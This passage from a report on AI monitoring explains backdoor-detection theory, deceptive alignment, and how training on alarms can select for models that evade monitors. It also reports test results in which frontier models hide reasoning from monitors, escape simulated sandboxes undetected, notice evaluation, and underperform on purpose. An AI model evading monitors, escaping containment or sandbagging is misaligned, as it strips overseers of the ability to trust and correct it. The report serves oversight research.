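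A better remedy is to add a monitor whose standard comes from another source, such as GAVEL's written rules, which forbid a behaviour however often the model does it. A rule against copying a total when the user asked for a calculation could flag all 200 cases if a detector for copying worked, but somebody would have to think of the habit first.

### What the theory of backdoors proves

Christiano and colleagues analyse a game in which a defender sees a model and one input and must say whether the input triggers a backdoor. This game also depends on a trusted starting point. The attacker must choose the original model before the trigger is drawn at random, and may then change at most a fraction ε of that model's answers.

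The game fixes the original model before the trigger is picked at random, and this order matters. Suppose every model in some class answers "yes" on exactly one input. If the attacker could choose the original after learning the trigger, they could choose the model that answers "yes" on the trigger and alter it to answer "yes" on some other random input instead. Whichever model the defender received, they would almost always see a "yes" somewhere and a "no" on an unrelated input. No defence could beat guessing, because the attacker would have removed an odd behaviour instead of adding one, and only the history would show which version came first. For a real model, there may be no trusted original to compare it with.

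With the order fixed and unlimited computing time, the defender's best possible chance of being right is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) is a quantity that grows in proportion to dε. The number d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of models is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which models in the class can give every possible combination of yes and no answers. The defence works as follows:

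1. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and labels them with the suspect model's own answers.
2. Using only this sample, it predicts the answer on the suspicious input.
3. It repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.
4. It raises an alarm if the vote differs from the model's answer.

If ε is one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and there is at least a four-in-five chance that the attacker changed none of them. With d = 100, the defender is right at least 99.8% of the time.

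This is essentially the simplest design from the opening section, a surrogate that raises an alarm when it disagrees with the model, and there is now a proof that it can work. But the proof relies on a surrogate that almost always predicts the original model's answer correctly, with an error rate of about 0.05% in this example. The surrogates for real networks disagreed with them on 2% to 20% of inputs. The game also counts only departures that change the answer, so it leaves out correct answers reached through unusual reasoning.

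The prediction step takes exponential time in general, but if a class of models has a fast learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead. The earlier defence for decision trees, which counts the questions on the input's path, is faster still, because it takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the model reached its answer instead of predicting what the answer should be.

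The negative result for general circuits, which are programs built from simple logical steps, depends on two unproven cryptographic assumptions. The first is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that an efficient method can scramble any two programs with the same behaviour so that nobody can feasibly tell the scrambled versions apart. If both hold, then for any defender with a realistic amount of computing time, there is an attacker against which it does not do noticeably better than a coin toss, even when the attacker changes the answer on only one input. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, so the obstacle is computation. The paper leaves open whether circuits with few layers are defendable.

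Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model cooperates when its input contains signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. The altered model in the game corresponds to the deceptive model, and the trigger corresponds to an input on which it misbehaves. The analogy fails because the defence depends on a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's training and architecture would determine which inputs make it misbehave. Those inputs might be easier or harder to detect than random ones.

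A surrogate trained on a deceptive model's answers is also suspect, because its learning process is similar to the one that produced the deception. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about mechanistic defences, which might identify the part of the model that recognises training, but they had few examples.

They also think a trained network could plausibly be obfuscated in an informal sense, since people already find networks hard to read. But unlike the defender in the game, developers have the training data and a record of the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who knew the secret key used to build the model could find the trigger easily.

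### When alarms feed back into training

Suppose a model misbehaves on 100 of 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90 of these cases. The developers then penalise the model for every alarm until the alarms stop.

| | Tasks with misbehaviour | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | 100 | 90 |
| After, if the model stopped misbehaving | 0 | 0 |
| After, if it stopped only where the monitor could detect it | 10 | 0 |
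| After, if it switched to misbehaviour that the monitor misses | 100 | 0 |

The alarms have stopped in all three outcomes, so the developers can't use them to tell which outcome they got. The model doesn't need a representation of the monitor for this to happen, because the penalty favours whatever raises fewer alarms. Training can also weaken monitors that read activations, as it did for one of the backdoors that Keenan and colleagues tested.

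Developers can avoid this by keeping the monitor's results out of training. They can still use an alarm to block an output, send it to a reviewer or start an investigation, but they give up the most obvious way to correct behaviour that they have just caught.

It is also hard to keep the monitors separate from training. A team that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms can favor a version whose faults the monitor misses, though this selects for evasion much more weakly than a penalty at every training step would. Fixing the cause of an alarm and retraining also lets some information from the monitor influence the model. A partial solution is to keep one monitor, preferably one with different inputs, for a final check, as researchers do with test data. Its result becomes less informative each time somebody changes the model in response.

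*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the usefulness of monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

### When the model changes after extraction

Rules extracted from a network describe its weights at the time of extraction. Suppose a neuron's activation was always between 2 and 4 on the reference set, and the monitor raises an alarm outside this range. An update then halves the neuron's activations and doubles the weights that carry them to the next layer, so every output stays the same. Ordinary inputs now give values from 1 to 2, and almost all of them raise false alarms. An unusual input that used to give 6 now gives 3 and raises no alarm.

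The rules for NASA's flight controller had this problem because the network kept learning in flight, and language models may come to have it too. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026) summarises a warning, from a study based on interviews with 25 experts, that future systems might continue to update their weights between sessions.

The obvious remedy is to extract the rules again after each update, but how practical that is depends on the method. Prophecy took 81 seconds to extract rules from one layer of CLIP, so engineers could easily repeat that. The transcoders behind CRV's attribution graphs needed 10 billion tokens of training text, and repeating that training for a model that changes every week would take a lot of compute.

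The engineers can quickly check whether the rules are out of date by running the old reference set through the updated network. A jump in alarms shows that ordinary processing has changed. This check wouldn't reveal the unusual input that now gives 3. To find cases like that, the engineers would also need to keep some known departures and test whether the monitor still catches them.

Extracting the rules again after an update also resets what counts as normal, so any bad behavior the model learned in the update becomes part of the new rules. Readable rules have an advantage over a distance score here, because an engineer can compare the old and new lists, if they are short enough to read, and ask why a condition has appeared or disappeared.

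### Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor

On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published evidence that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual monitoring setup, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

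According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning text when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use.

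In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach. The monitor was given only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs across all sandboxes. When it tried to escape from the weakest sandbox, it succeeded undetected 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

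Ordinary development seems to cause part of the trend, even when nobody trains a model against a monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing out their reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning text.

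AISI's results, as reported, concern monitors that read actions and text, so they aren't evidence that monitors of internals are getting worse. A model that solves a 40-minute problem without writing anything still has to compute the answer in its activations. A model's ability to leave a topic out of its text on request also doesn't show that it can control which of its neurons are active. If anything, the results make monitors of internals more valuable, because less of the reasoning is visible elsewhere.

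However, they don't make such monitors easier to build. CRV learned from written steps that a judge had marked right or wrong, and a judge can't mark steps that a model never writes. The reference set also becomes harder to trust. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, so activations recorded during tests may describe how a model works when it suspects a test. A monitor built from them might raise many false alarms in real use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网科技 also reports. This doesn't show whether that knowledge changes a model's activations in ways that matter to a monitor.

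AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats activations as a source of evidence alongside reasoning text and actions, but warns that a model's internals may not stay readable either. Taylor calls methods that examine internals a promising backstop that is not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Developers are starting to use simple probes in products, while more advanced methods remain experimental.

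AISI's earlier experiments fit this assessment. In 2025, it tested whether probes could detect two Llama models that had been told to underperform. The probes worked extremely well on the smaller model and simple tasks, where an automated monitor that read only the outputs performed poorly. They had problems with the larger model and harder tasks.
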